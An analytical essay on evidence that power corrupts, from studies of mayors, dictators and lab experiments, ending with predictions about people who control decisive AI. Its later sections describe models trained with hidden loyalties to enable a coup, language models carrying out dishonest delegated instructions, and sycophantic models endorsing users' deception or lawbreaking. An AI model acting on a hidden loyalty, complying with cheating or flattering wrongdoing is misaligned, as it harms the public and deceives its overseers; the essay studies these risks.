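Researchers need to study real officials to see what years of power do, but long-serving officials are not typical. A mayor who wins three elections may be unusually capable, or unusually good at doing favours. Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017), in *Tenure in office and public procurement*, addressed this problem in two ways, using data on auctions for public works that Italian towns held between 2000 and 2005.

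First, they looked at very close elections. A town where the sitting mayor wins with 50.3 percent of the vote is probably much like a town where the mayor loses with 49.7 percent. If the two towns then buy their roads and schools on different terms, the difference probably comes from having an experienced mayor instead of a new one.

This makes the towns comparable, but the winner has been elected before and the newcomer hasn't, so a talent for winning elections could still explain some of the difference. The second method deals with that better. In March 1993 Italy limited mayors to two terms, and terms that had begun before the reform did not count. As Coviello and Gagliarducci explain, mayors already in office could be re-elected twice more, while those elected afterwards could be re-elected only once. Towns held their elections in different years, so whether a mayor had the chance of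 an extra term depended on his town's election date rather than his character.

The calendar isn't quite equivalent to random assignment, because the same law also introduced direct elections. Town councils had chosen the earlier mayors and may have preferred a different sort of person. Still, the two methods have different weaknesses and produced the same result, which makes it less likely that either weakness explains it.

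The longer a mayor had been in office, the fewer firms bid in the town's auctions for contracts and the more the town paid. The winner was more likely to be local, and the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly. Coviello and Gagliarducci think that mayors gradually come to collude with a few favoured firms, and they found less support for other explanations. They didn't observe bribes, though. A mayor might also keep choosing the same builder because he trusts the builder to finish on time, but that would not obviously explain why the work cost more.

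This is probably the best evidence that holding office for longer makes officials' conduct worse, because the power was real and lasted for years, and the comparison doesn't depend much on who sought power. But the mayors may not have become worse people. An earlier version of the paper, *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (2010), proposes a model in which mayors learn over time which firms are willing to collude. A mayor who would have taken a kickback on his first day may not know whom to ask until he has been in office for years.

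On the character view, the mayor's honesty never changes and only his opportunities do. The study does a good job of ruling out the selection view, but it can't distinguish the change view from the character view, because nobody measured the mayors' honesty when they took office. The distinction may not matter much to a town that overpays for public works in either case.

### Hubris syndrome

In 2009 David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary in the 1970s, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that some heads of government undergo a personality change in office, which they called hubris syndrome. They described it as "a disorder of the possession of power" that follows great success, years in office and weak constraints, and usually fades once the leader loses power.

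Owen and Davidson listed fourteen symptoms of hubris syndrome. Seven come from the standard criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, and two more overlap with other personality disorders. The remaining five, which they thought were unique to the syndrome, include identifying oneself with the nation, speaking of oneself as "we", and being certain that history or God will vindicate one's decisions. A leader must have at least three symptoms, including one of these five. Owen and Davidson reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and judged that David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had the syndrome.

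If they are right, their account is the change view in its purest form, since the disorder begins after a leader takes power and ends when the power does. It would also cover people whom experiments can't study. In one striking example, Thatcher told reporters in 1989, after ten years as prime minister, "We have become a grandmother."

But Owen and Davidson made their diagnoses from biographies and other published accounts, without examining any of the leaders. Biographers know how a leader's war or policy turned out, and they look for arrogance if it failed but describe the same stubbornness as resolve if it succeeded. A fairer test would give several judges descriptions of leaders' behaviour with the names and outcomes removed, and see whether they agreed. Owen had also spent years in Parliament as a political opponent of Thatcher, which is a reason to want other judges, though it doesn't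 make him wrong.

The criteria are a problem too, because they require only three of fourteen symptoms, and some of the symptoms are close to normal parts of the job. Presidents are supposed to speak for the nation, and most think about their place in history. A former leader who no longer talks this way may have recovered, or may no longer have occasion to.

Even if the diagnoses are right, only five of the roughly three dozen people who held the two offices in that century had the syndrome. Owen and Davidson's evidence therefore suggests that high office does this to a minority, but it doesn't show how they differ from the rest. They may have faced the fewest constraints, or been closest to the syndrome before they took office. Without comparable evidence from before they took office, or on similar politicians who lost, the study can raise the change view as a possibility but can't test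 it against the other two.

### Dictators who gather personal control

British prime ministers and American presidents answer to parties, courts and voters. Dictators come closer to Acton's absolute power, and their power also varies over time. Some share it with a party or a group of officers, while others come to control everything themselves. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz tracked how much power each dictator held, year by year, in dictatorships since 1946. They used signs such as whether the dictator personally controlled the security services and whether he appointed people to high office for their loyalty.

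Geddes, Wright and Frantz found that dictators usually gain personal control by taking it from the people who helped them into power. This is easiest when those people were already divided, because they can't credibly threaten to act together to remove the dictator. Regimes where one man holds most of the power are less likely to give way to democracy and more likely to end violently. A later study by Frantz, Wright and two others found that repression tends to increase as a dictator's personal control grows.

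This fits Acton's second claim. Fixed traits alone can't explain why a dictator becomes more repressive as his control grows. But, as the character view predicts, those traits may have started to affect how he ruled only once his colleagues could no longer restrain him.

Geddes and her colleagues mostly explain dictators' behaviour without psychology. A dictator who loses office may well lose his freedom or his life, so he has good reason to purge rivals whether or not power has changed him. This doesn't fit easily with the theory that power makes people less sensitive to threats, because a dictator with great personal control has removed many of the people who could threaten him but may still be very frightened of the rest.

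Selection could also operate among the dictators. One who hesitates to imprison his old allies may never gain full personal control, or may lose his position to someone less hesitant, so the rulers with the most personal control are probably those who were most willing to imprison allies. The measure of personal control adds to the problem because it counts some of the conduct that such control might be thought to cause, such as purging army officers.

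Saddam Hussein's career shows how hard it is to separate these possibilities in a single case. Within days of becoming president of Iraq in July 1979, he had dozens of senior party members arrested at a meeting, and about twenty were soon executed. The presidency can hardly have changed him that quickly, but he had already been the country's second most powerful man for about a decade. The purge could equally reflect the kind of man who reaches the top or the effect of those years near it.

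## Which conditions restrain people who hold power

Dictators tend to become more repressive as their colleagues lose the means to stop them. This fits the change, character and selection views, but we can't tell from any of them which restraints work. Researchers have studied several conditions: whether other people are watching, whether voters or courts can punish power holders, whether people respect them, whether they gained power fairly, and how much control they have over their own lives.

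### Whether anyone is watching

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. The experimenters made people feel powerful or powerless for a short time, then measured prosocial behaviour such as helping, donating and cooperating. On average, power made no detectable difference. It also made none across the 29 effects from experiments that gave people actual control over others (*g* = −0.10, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.15), so the weaknesses of priming can't explain the lack of a detectable difference.

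Individual experiments gave very different results, though. Zhu and colleagues' estimates imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of nearly 0.7, so power would make people much more generous in some settings and much less generous in others. Being observed seemed to matter. Powerful people were more prosocial than powerless ones when others could see what they did (*g* = 0.75) and tended to be less prosocial when nobody could (*g* = −0.37), although the interval for the second estimate extends just past zero.

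If this is right, a powerful man gives generously at a charity dinner and is mean at home. But the evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. Zhu and colleagues classified only 10 effects as involving visible acts and 13 as involving unseen ones, and could not classify the other 83. The 10 visible effects come from four papers, two of which report experiments with identical group sizes and proportions of women. These may be the same experiments, counted once from an unpublished version and once from a published one. Those two papers supply the three largest of the 10 effects. The six effects from the other two papers average about 0.6.

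Five of the 13 unseen effects appear in the published table beside a confidence interval of the opposite sign, such as −0.86 with an interval from 0.40 to 1.32. An interval has to contain its own estimate, so either the effect or the interval must be wrong. Most likely, the researchers reversed the sign of the effects so that a negative number always meant less generosity, and forgot to reverse the intervals. In that case the effects are correct. If the intervals are correct instead, the simple average of the 13 moves from −0.41 to 0.14, and the evidence that powerful people behave worse in private disappears.

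The effect of visibility is also hard to separate from that of self-interest. In half of the visible cases, the request for help emphasised what the helper would gain, and such requests had a similar effect across the whole analysis (*g* = 0.72). Powerful people may be more willing to help when they benefit, and admiration may be one of the benefits they want.

A common explanation for why powerful people misbehave is that they might stop caring what others think. Most people avoid bullying and cheating partly because a bad reputation loses them friends and invites punishment, and powerful people have less to fear from either. Imada and colleagues tested this explanation in three preregistered studies with about 830 people. In two of them, recalling an event in which they had power didn't make people feel powerful. In the third, the researchers asked for a much more detailed account of the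 event. People who recalled having power then felt more powerful than a neutral group, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but they cared just as much about their reputations (5.10 against 5.00 on a seven-point scale).

With about 85 people in each group, the third study could have missed a small drop in concern, but a drop of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation would not fit the data well. Imada and colleagues suggest that how powerful someone feels may matter less than how much power other people have over him. A bully can ignore his reputation only if the people who dislike him can't do anything about it. The three studies didn't vary how much power other people had over the participants.

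### Whether anyone can punish them

Brazilian mayors offer a much better test, because voters can punish only some of them at the next election. Mayors can serve only two consecutive terms, so those in their second mostly don't have to think about re-election. They may run again after a break, but few former mayors return.

In 2003 the Brazilian government began choosing towns by public lottery and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, read the reports on 476 towns and worked out how much of the audited money had been lost to rigged contracts, embezzlement and inflated invoices. In Itapetinga, for example, officials called for bids on school lunch contracts an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother applied in time.

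Towns with a first-term mayor lost 5.5 percent of the audited money to corruption, and towns with a second-term mayor lost 7.4 percent. After allowing for other differences between the towns, Ferraz and Finan estimated that mayors who could be re-elected stole 27 percent less, or about $55,000 less in a typical town.

Second-term mayors have also won more elections than first-term mayors, so they may be more skilful politicians, and they have had longer to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan looked at very close elections, as the Italian study did. They also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and with first-term mayors who had as much political experience. The gap remained each time. They accept that they can't completely rule out learning, which is a serious possibility given the evidence that Italian mayors ran worse auctions the longer they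 stayed in office.

But learning doesn't easily explain where the gap appeared. In towns with local media or a public prosecutor, first-term and second-term mayors stole about the same share. In towns without local media, the prospect of re-election reduced corruption by nine percentage points. The gap was also larger where elections were competitive. This pattern fits mayors who respond to the risk of punishment. If a newspaper or a prosecutor might expose a mayor, he has a reason to behave even in his last term. A mayor who is just learning to steal should learn about as fast with a newspaper in town as without one. But only about 80 of the towns lacked local media, so the nine-point figure is probably imprecise.

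Ferraz and Finan also counted violations that voters were unlikely to notice, such as serving school lunches past their expiry date or spending health money on teachers' salaries. As they had expected, the prospect of re-election did not reduce these violations in the same way. The comparison isn't perfect, because some of them were probably unintentional mismanagement, but it fits the idea that elections restrain officials mainly in what voters can see.

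Their model of a corrupt mayor's choice in his first term helps to explain the results. He can take a sum *r* now and lose the next election, or behave honestly and win it. He steals now only if

r > δ(μ + E)

where μ is what he expects to be able to steal in a second term, E is the pleasure he gets from being mayor, and δ is how much he values the future compared with the present. Otherwise he waits. In this model, power doesn't change anyone, and the mayor who steals in his second term was corrupt all along. Elections reduce theft in the first term, but they do it by giving dishonest mayors a reason to act like honest ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart. A clean record from a time when voters could still punish someone is therefore weaker evidence of good character than it seems.

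The audits may also have restrained mayors. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, another study of Brazilian towns, estimates that audits reduced corruption by about 567,000 reais per town per year, counting their effects on other towns. This may be because voters can use an audit to remove a bad mayor, and because a mayor who has been audited may expect another audit. Both explanations require that someone can act on what the auditors find.

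### Leaders with few constraints

National leaders are harder to study because the state of the economy affects who stays in office. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got round this by looking at 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy. They compared each country's average growth in the years before the death with its average growth in the years after. The variance of that change should be

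2σ²/T + 2θ²s²(1 − ρ)

Here σ is how much growth normally varies from year to year, T is the number of years in each average, s is how much leaders differ in quality, θ is how much their quality affects growth, and ρ is how closely successors resemble the leaders they replace. If leaders made no difference, θ would be zero and only the first term would remain.

Jones and Olken found that growth changed more after leaders' deaths than the first term alone would predict. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. They found this effect only in autocracies, and it was strongest where the autocrat faced no parties or legislatures.

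This finding resembles the character view applied to whole countries, because a ruler's personal qualities matter more when fewer people can overrule him. It doesn't show that unconstrained rulers behave worse, because Jones and Olken measured how far growth moved in either direction. An autocrat who ran the economy well counts as much as one who ruined it. Growth is also a poor measure of abuse, since an economy can grow quickly while the government tortures its opponents. *Leader Value Added*, a later study published by the World Bank, points out that the finding also reveals little about what any particular leader contributed.

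The result for democracies has another possible explanation. If a dead president's deputy takes over and follows the same policies, ρ is close to 1 and the second term is close to zero, however much power the president had. So finding no effect could mean that parliaments and courts constrain leaders, or that parties replace leaders with similar people. Either would limit the harm that one bad leader can do, but only constraints would help if the whole party were bad.

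### Respect and legitimacy

In the experiment by Fast and colleagues, students with power but no status gave their partners the most demeaning tasks. Students with both power and status were no more demeaning than students with little power, whose partners could retaliate. If power alone corrupted people, the students with both should have behaved worse than those with little power. With about 55 students in each group, though, Fast and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference.

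The list also included ordinary tasks, such as telling a joke or doing five push-ups. The combination of power and low status made no detectable difference to how many of those the students chose, so the students with power and low status weren't simply more demanding. Fast and colleagues think that people resent a lack of respect and that power frees them to act on the resentment, but this is a guess because they didn't measure resentment.

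They also didn't test the remedies they suggest. According to Kellogg School's *Power corrupts, especially when it lacks status*, Galinsky recommends making people with power but little status feel valued, and Fast suggests offering them a chance of promotion or a bonus for treating others well. The same group later studied employees in powerful but poorly regarded jobs and advised managers to avoid creating such jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2016).

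This finding is useful for anyone who runs a prison or a benefits office, but it is less relevant to rulers, who usually receive plenty of respect, or at least outward signs of it. A ruler might still feel despised, but one experiment with students can't show whether that would make him crueller.

Power is legitimate when people think its holder gained it fairly. In 2008 Joris Lammers and three colleagues reported that powerful people were bolder than powerless people only when the difference in power was legitimate. When it was illegitimate, the powerless were at least as bold, including in their willingness to negotiate and take risks. This may help explain why some regimes seen as illegitimate face revolts. But the researchers measured boldness rather than misconduct, and they relied partly on priming.

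The few studies of legitimacy and misconduct disagree. Arbitrary power went with greed in the biscuit experiment, while deserved power went with hypocrisy in the experiments on double standards. Either result is easy to explain after the fact. People who think they earned their power may feel entitled to more, and people who know they didn't may take what they can before they lose it. Until a large study measures both attitudes and behaviour, legitimacy shouldn't count as a restraint.

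### Power over others and control over one's own life

A senior post usually gives its holder both power over other people and more control over their own life. Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues (2018), in *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not*, argue that only power over others does harm. In three surveys, they asked people how much power they had over others and how much control they had over their own lives. They also asked how verbally aggressive the participants were, or how far they agreed with statements such as "I'm perfectly willing to profit at the expense of others". The table gives the link between each kind of power and bad behaviour, in standard deviations, holding the other kind constant.

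| Participants | Behaviour | Power over others | Control over own life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 793 Polish adults | Verbal aggression | 0.28 | −0.20 |
| 445 American employees | Exploiting others | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| 557 Polish employees | Both | 0.25 | −0.30 |

In all three surveys, if two managers have equal power over their staff, the one who feels more in control of her own life tends to report less aggression. This link with control was not quite significant in the American survey (*p* = .06).

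In their last survey, Cislak and colleagues recruited people at every job level. Top managers reported much more power over others than ordinary employees did, and more control over their own lives. Power over others was linked to more aggression and exploitation, and control over one's own life to less, so the two largely cancelled out. Top managers were only slightly more aggressive than ordinary employees (4.10 against 3.80 on a seven-point scale) and not detectably more inclined to exploit others. This could explain why studies comparing senior and junior people often find little difference.

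The link between control over one's own life and aggression could also be partly a product of the statistics. In the first survey, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.01) until the researchers held power over others constant. The two kinds of power overlap, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.47, so separating their effects depends on people who have a lot of one and little of the other. This method is legitimate, but it is sensitive to how well a few questions measure each kind of power, and the first survey measured power over others with a single question.

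The surveys also can't show whether people's sense of power came before their behaviour. Aggressive people may believe they dominate others, and people whose lives are going well may have fewer reasons to shout. Everybody rated their own behaviour, so a manager who exploits people without noticing would appear innocent. An experiment could fix much of this by giving some participants control over a partner's pay, others control over their own, and others both.

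If the result holds up, an organisation could give ambitious people more say over their own work without putting them in charge of anyone. Cislak and colleagues cite research in which people who wanted high positions wanted freedom more than influence over others, so this might satisfy them. The result might also help to explain why some dictators are so cruel. A ruler whose enemies will kill him if he falls has enormous power over others and perhaps little sense of control over his own life, which on this account is the worst combination. This is only speculation, because such a ruler is so unlike an employee filling in a questionnaire.

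### Which restraints have the best evidence

Being answerable ranks first because researchers observed real officials stealing money, and because the comparison doesn't depend on who wanted the job. Jones and Olken's work supports it indirectly by showing that constraints limit how much one leader can change a country. Being watched ranks second, mostly because mayors in Brazil behaved better where local media could expose them. The meta-analysis alone would not justify that rank. The two conditions are hard to separate outside a laboratory, because voters can't punish what they don't know about and a newspaper matters less if nobody can act on what it prints.

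Respect ranks above personal control because it was tested in an experiment that assigned status and power at random, although that was the only direct test and it was small. Cislak and colleagues had far more participants, but surveys can't establish that personal control restrains anyone. Legitimacy comes last because it can either reduce or increase misconduct.

This is a ranking of evidence, and a condition with weak evidence may still turn out to be a strong restraint.

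| Rank | Condition | Strength of the evidence | A test that could change the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone can punish the power holder | Good | Following the same mayors from their first term into their last, with a measure of honesty taken before they were elected |
| 2 | Others can see what he does | Moderate | Giving people real control over others' money and choosing at random whose decisions become public |
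| 3 | People respect him | Weak | A preregistered repeat of the task experiment with several hundred people per group |
| 4 | He controls his own life | Weak | Assigning control over oneself and power over others separately |
| 5 | He came by his power fairly | Very weak | Assigning power fairly or arbitrarily and recording how much people take |

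## What the findings predict about people who control decisive AI

Someone who controlled decisive AI would have nobody above him, because by definition he could override everyone else's opposition. Even a corrupt mayor in a town without a newspaper has prosecutors and a national government above him. Nobody has decisive AI, and no study has observed anyone with this kind of power. To predict how such a person would behave, we have to extrapolate from findings about students, managers, mayors and dictators, whose situations all differ from his.

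### Who might control it

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They worry about three situations. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone involved in training a widely used system might give it a loyalty that would stay hidden even after armies and ministries had adopted the system. Or a few people might keep exclusive control of AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

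Control could fall to a president, the head of an AI laboratory, or a handful of engineers, and these cases differ psychologically. A president has won elections, and the head of a laboratory has probably spent years raising money and outmanoeuvring rivals. An engineer who builds a hidden loyalty into a model may never have managed anybody. He would be closer to the students in the experiments, who got power without seeking it, except that he would have decided to take it.

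Control of decisive AI could also pass from one kind of organization to another. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, its co-founder Greg Brockman said he expected the laboratory to be a nonprofit until the end of that year, then a company, and finally a "Government project (when: ??)".

In practice, AI can be more or less decisive. A government's AI might be powerful enough to crush any opposition at home but not to override a foreign power with nuclear weapons. The government's leader would then be unchecked by his own citizens but still afraid of the foreign power, which is roughly the position of many dictators today.

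### The argument, premise by premise

People who expect power over decisive AI to corrupt usually reason something like this:

1. In studies, people with power behave worse than people without it.
2. The effect grows, or at least lasts, when power is greater and people hold it for longer.
3. The usual checks on power would be absent.
4. So we should expect people who control decisive AI to behave worse than they did before.

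The first premise is true only of some kinds of power and some kinds of behaviour. Asking people to remember a time when they had power has few effects that researchers can reliably reproduce, and across dozens of experiments power had no effect on average on helping and sharing. The best support comes from the games in which leaders took money from their followers. They justify a narrower premise, that people take from others more often when they can take more and nobody can stop them.

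The second premise is the weakest. In Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment, the most powerful leaders were twice as likely to choose selfishly as the least powerful, but nobody can extend that trend from a few dollars to a whole country. The kind of act also changes, and someone who would cut a follower's pay by 20 points might be horrified at the idea of imprisoning him. The evidence on time in power is a bit better, because Italian mayors who stayed in office longer bought public works on worse terms. But leaders in the laboratory whose power stayed the same were no greedier after fifteen decisions than at the start.

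The third premise is nearly true by definition. If a court or an army could still punish the controllers, their AI wouldn't be decisive. It is uncertain whether anyone will get into that position. Even then, a few checks would remain, such as conscience, the wish to be liked, disagreements within the controlling group, and perhaps a refusal by the AI.

The conclusion depends less on the first premise than it seems to. More money went missing under Brazilian mayors who no longer had to face voters, and Ferraz and Finan could explain this without supposing that office had changed anyone. A person whose values never changed would still behave worse after losing the reasons that had kept him in line. So even if the change view is completely wrong, the third premise alone is a reason to worry about anyone who was behaving well for fear of the consequences, though nobody knows how many people that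 is.

The conclusion is also only relative, so a kind person could become a little less kind and still be a good ruler by historical standards. But the harm would also depend on how much power the person had. A manager who stops listening to bad news might lose a customer or two, while someone with decisive AI who made the same mistake could starve a region.

### What each view predicts

If power corrupts people, we should expect even a well-chosen person to get worse, mostly after it was too late for anyone to intervene. A clean record would therefore be little reassurance. The sensible precautions would be to limit the power, divide it, and take it back after a short time. Taking it back would be impossible unless the AI or someone outside the controlling group could enforce the deadline.

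The character view makes the choice of person far more important. Jones and Olken found that leaders' personal qualities affected economic growth most in countries where nobody could overrule them, and nobody could overrule a person who controlled decisive AI. That person's rule would probably be much better or much worse than government by constrained politicians. It is hard to judge candidates' character in advance, because everyone who might come to hold such power is living under constraints now. A ruthless founder who knows that investors, regulators and staff are watching may behave like a decent one for twenty years.

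Power may also make people give less weight to outside pressure, as Galinsky and colleagues argued, and outside pressure includes good advice. A well-meaning person who controls decisive AI might do great harm by acting on a mistaken idea with total confidence.

If the selection view is right, the danger starts with who competes to build the most capable AI. Winning takes money, ambition and a willingness to go ahead while others hesitate. That might favour reckless or domineering people, but it might also favour people who can persuade idealistic researchers to work for them, which would reward at least the appearance of good character. In the dice studies, dishonest students in India were drawn to government work, while those in Denmark were put off it, so whether a job attracts honest or dishonest people depends on what it offers. Nobody seems to have given a comparable test to the leaders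 of AI companies or the people who want their jobs.

We could not tell these views apart by watching what happened, because each could explain cruelty by whoever ruled. There would be only one ruler or small group to observe, with no comparison group and probably no second trial.

### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation can show how much each view would matter if it were true. Every number in it is an assumption. Suppose that people's readiness to commit a grave abuse, such as jailing opponents to keep control, follows a bell curve, and that 5 percent of adults would do it if they had the chance. The threshold then lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average person. The share of people beyond it is

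1 − Φ((1.645 − s) / w)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point, s is how far the group as a whole sits towards abuse, in standard deviations, and w is how spread out its members are compared with the general population. For ordinary people without power, s is 0 and w is 1.

| Assumption about the people who get control | Share who would commit grave abuse |
|---|---|
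| They resemble everyone else, and power has no effect | 5% |
| Power moves everyone 0.2 standard deviations towards abuse | 7.4% |
| Power leaves the average alone but spreads people out by a fifth | 8.5% |
| They start 0.37 standard deviations closer to abuse than average | 10% |
| They start one standard deviation closer | 26% |
| They start one standard deviation closer, and power adds 0.2 | 33% |

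A shift of only 0.2 raises the number of abusers by almost half, and most of the experiments on power were too small to detect a shift that small reliably. In the third row, which is a version of the character view, the average stays the same, but what happens to a country ruled by one person depends on that person rather than on the average.

Selection can matter more than either, though one standard deviation is a large difference. The 0.37 in the fourth row is about the highest value consistent with Anderson and colleagues' study of careers for disagreeable people in the most powerful one percent, and disagreeableness is only loosely related to readiness to jail opponents. If AI laboratories instead attracted people a quarter of a standard deviation more scrupulous than average, the share would fall to about 3 percent. Danish students drawn to public administration were more scrupulous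 than the other students by that margin.

The starting figure is also a guess. If it is 1 percent instead of 5, the shift of 0.2 standard deviations gives 1.7 percent, and one standard deviation of selection gives 9 percent. No one knows whether readiness for extreme acts follows a bell curve, and the calculation uses the tail, where the answer matters most.

The same arithmetic supports dividing control. If three people each had a 26 percent chance of being willing to abuse it, and nothing could happen unless all three agreed, the chance of abuse would be under 2 percent. That figure assumes each person's willingness is independent of the others'. In reality they would probably have chosen one another, and one might persuade the other two.

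### Ruling without anyone's cooperation

In Keltner's power paradox, people who abuse power lose it, because the group that granted it stops cooperating. Refusing to cooperate has sometimes worked even against armed men. The Soviet officials who tried to seize power in August 1991 gave up within three days, partly because some of the soldiers and commandos they relied on would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues think the need for other people's cooperation has long protected countries against coups, and that AI could remove that need. If machines fly the drones, collect the taxes and read the intercepted messages, a general strike by the people who used to do those jobs does not hurt the ruler.

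The protection that comes from a ruler's dependence on other people would weaken before it disappeared. People would still have to run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips, and for a while they would have great leverage. But a ruler who depends on 200 engineers is in a stronger position than one who depends on 200,000 soldiers and clerks, because he can pay each engineer a fortune, watch them all, and replace any who hesitate.

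Threatening to quit gives staff leverage only while the work depends on them. OpenAI's founders argued about nearly this point in 2017, when the laboratory was a small nonprofit that needed billions of dollars for computing. Its leaders were negotiating with Elon Musk, a co-founder and its main funder, over who would control a new company. Musk had told Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that the company would be "much more important than any individual" once it was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

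### Orders to machines

Human subordinates can also refuse particular orders. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested what happens when the subordinate is a machine. They gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating, such as reporting a die roll, and had some of them hand the task to a machine.

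People sought more cheating when they didn't have to ask for it explicitly. In one version they chose the data the machine would learn from, and in another they set it a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that about 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent were when they just set the machine a goal. The result was the same whether people chose to delegate or had to, so it can't have come from dishonest people choosing to use the machine.

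Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, either to other people or to large language models. The writers didn't always request more cheating from the models than from people, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Telling the models that cheating on this task was forbidden reduced their compliance but usually did not end it.

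A ruler who gives vague orders to a machine, instead of instructing a police chief, would never have to say, perhaps even to himself, what he wants done, and would be less likely to meet a refusal. Using a machine also removes the step at which, in Kipnis's account, bosses come to look down on the people who obey them, but that would do little for the people the machine acts on.

The experiments differ greatly from a purge, though. The participants had no authority over anybody, the sums were small, and someone who lies about dice may still strongly object to hurting people. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and developers can train newer ones to refuse more. That helps if the person giving the order can't change the training. The head of a laboratory, or a government that had taken one over, might be able to, whereas commanders in 1991 couldn't change a reluctant soldier's conscience.

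### Advisers who agree

Powerful people already hear too much praise, and AI may add to it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies of 11 leading models with human replies to people who described something they had done. The models endorsed the user's behaviour 49 percent more often than humans did, even when it involved deception or breaking the law.

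The Decoder describes one case in which somebody hung a bag of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was all right. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that the intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to accept responsibility in a quarrel or repair the relationship, and more certain they were right. They also trusted the flattering models more and preferred them, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery.

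An adviser who agrees too readily seems a plausible way for a decent ruler to go wrong. He might ask whether a crackdown was justified, and the adviser might praise his concern for public order. The minister in Galinsky and colleagues' account could come to believe in an order just by feeling that he had chosen it, and an adviser who agrees would make that easier. If one model had replaced most of the staff, a second opinion would come from the same model and repeat the first.

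But the human answers in the comparison came from strangers on Reddit, an internet forum, who had nothing to gain by being nice, whereas a president's human advisers have careers to protect. An AI adviser could flatter far more than a stranger would and still be franker than a frightened minister, but nobody has compared the two. The study also measured what ordinary people said they would do about personal quarrels, shortly after one conversation, so it doesn't show the effects of a year of agreeable advice. A controller who wanted the truth could ask for a model trained to argue with him, though the participants' preferences suggest that many would not.

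### Abundance and the shortness of experiments

One reason for optimism is that a person with decisive AI might be so rich that he had nothing to gain by exploiting people. Bendahan and colleagues' equation gives this some support, because further gains are worth almost nothing to somebody who already has everything, and even slight discomfort about exploiting people would outweigh them. A ruler who cared even slightly about other people could also make them all comfortable without noticing the expense.

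But wants tend to grow with means. According to OpenAI, Musk said during the 2017 negotiation that he didn't care about shares for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. The goal may be admirable, but it shows that a very rich person can still have a use for much more money. Other goods stay scarce however much the economy grows, including obedience, first place, and the satisfaction of seeing one's own religion or politics prevail. Acton's popes persecuted people for their beliefs, and a larger income would not have stopped them. Abundance that doesn't depend on people's work also removes one of a ruler's usual selfish reasons for keeping them healthy and educated.

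Secure power might reduce abuses driven by fear more than abuses driven by greed. Dictators purge their colleagues partly because losing office can mean death. A ruler whom nobody could remove would have less need for purges and might relax. If so, the worst period could be the struggle beforehand, when several people are close to decisive AI and each fears what the others will do with it.

Another reply is that laboratory effects are brief. A student put in charge for 40 minutes may be enjoying the novelty, which might wear off. Foulk suggested that managers who feel bad about being abusive one day may behave better the next. When Anderson and colleagues tested people 14 years after college, those who had gained power did not describe themselves as more disagreeable than the rest. This is decent evidence against a large, steady personality change in ordinary careers.

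This is less reassuring about decisive AI, because those managers still had people at home who could criticise them and bosses who could sack them. The effects in short experiments are short-lived because the experimenter takes the power away. The Italian mayors are better evidence than any experiment of how long the effects last while someone keeps power, since their towns continued to do worse. The mayors may have been learning how their office worked rather than changing, but a ruler could also learn how to use his position.

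### What OpenAI's founders expected of one another

Some people who might control decisive AI have thought about what it could do to them. The 2017 emails contain the frankest discussion of this made public. Musk wanted to appoint four of the new company's directors and let the other founders appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though this would "change quickly" as the board grew. With 16 directors, he expected to have about 25 percent of the influence, which he called the least he would be comfortable with.

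Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk on 20 September that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want that, but they thought his conduct in the negotiation showed how much control mattered to him, and they feared he would keep it when the time came "despite current intent to the contrary". Their argument is partly the change view, since they accepted that his present intention was sincere, but they also inferred his character from how he bargained. Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over.

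They also had doubts about Sam Altman, a co-founder who was in the talks and later became OpenAI's chief executive. They told him they didn't understand why the title mattered so much, and asked whether AGI was really his main motive and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that they had not objected to Musk's terms sooner because of the prospect of making money in two or three years. OpenAI says it came close to accepting those terms, so people who could see the danger of one-man control nearly agreed to it for the money.

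According to the same emails, Musk feared an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, and Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear.

OpenAI published the emails while Musk was suing it, and chose which ones to show. But ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the same passage about absolute control and says the emails came out in the court case, so there is little doubt about the wording. The emails are good evidence of what the founders feared, but they can't show what Musk would have done with that control, because he never got it.

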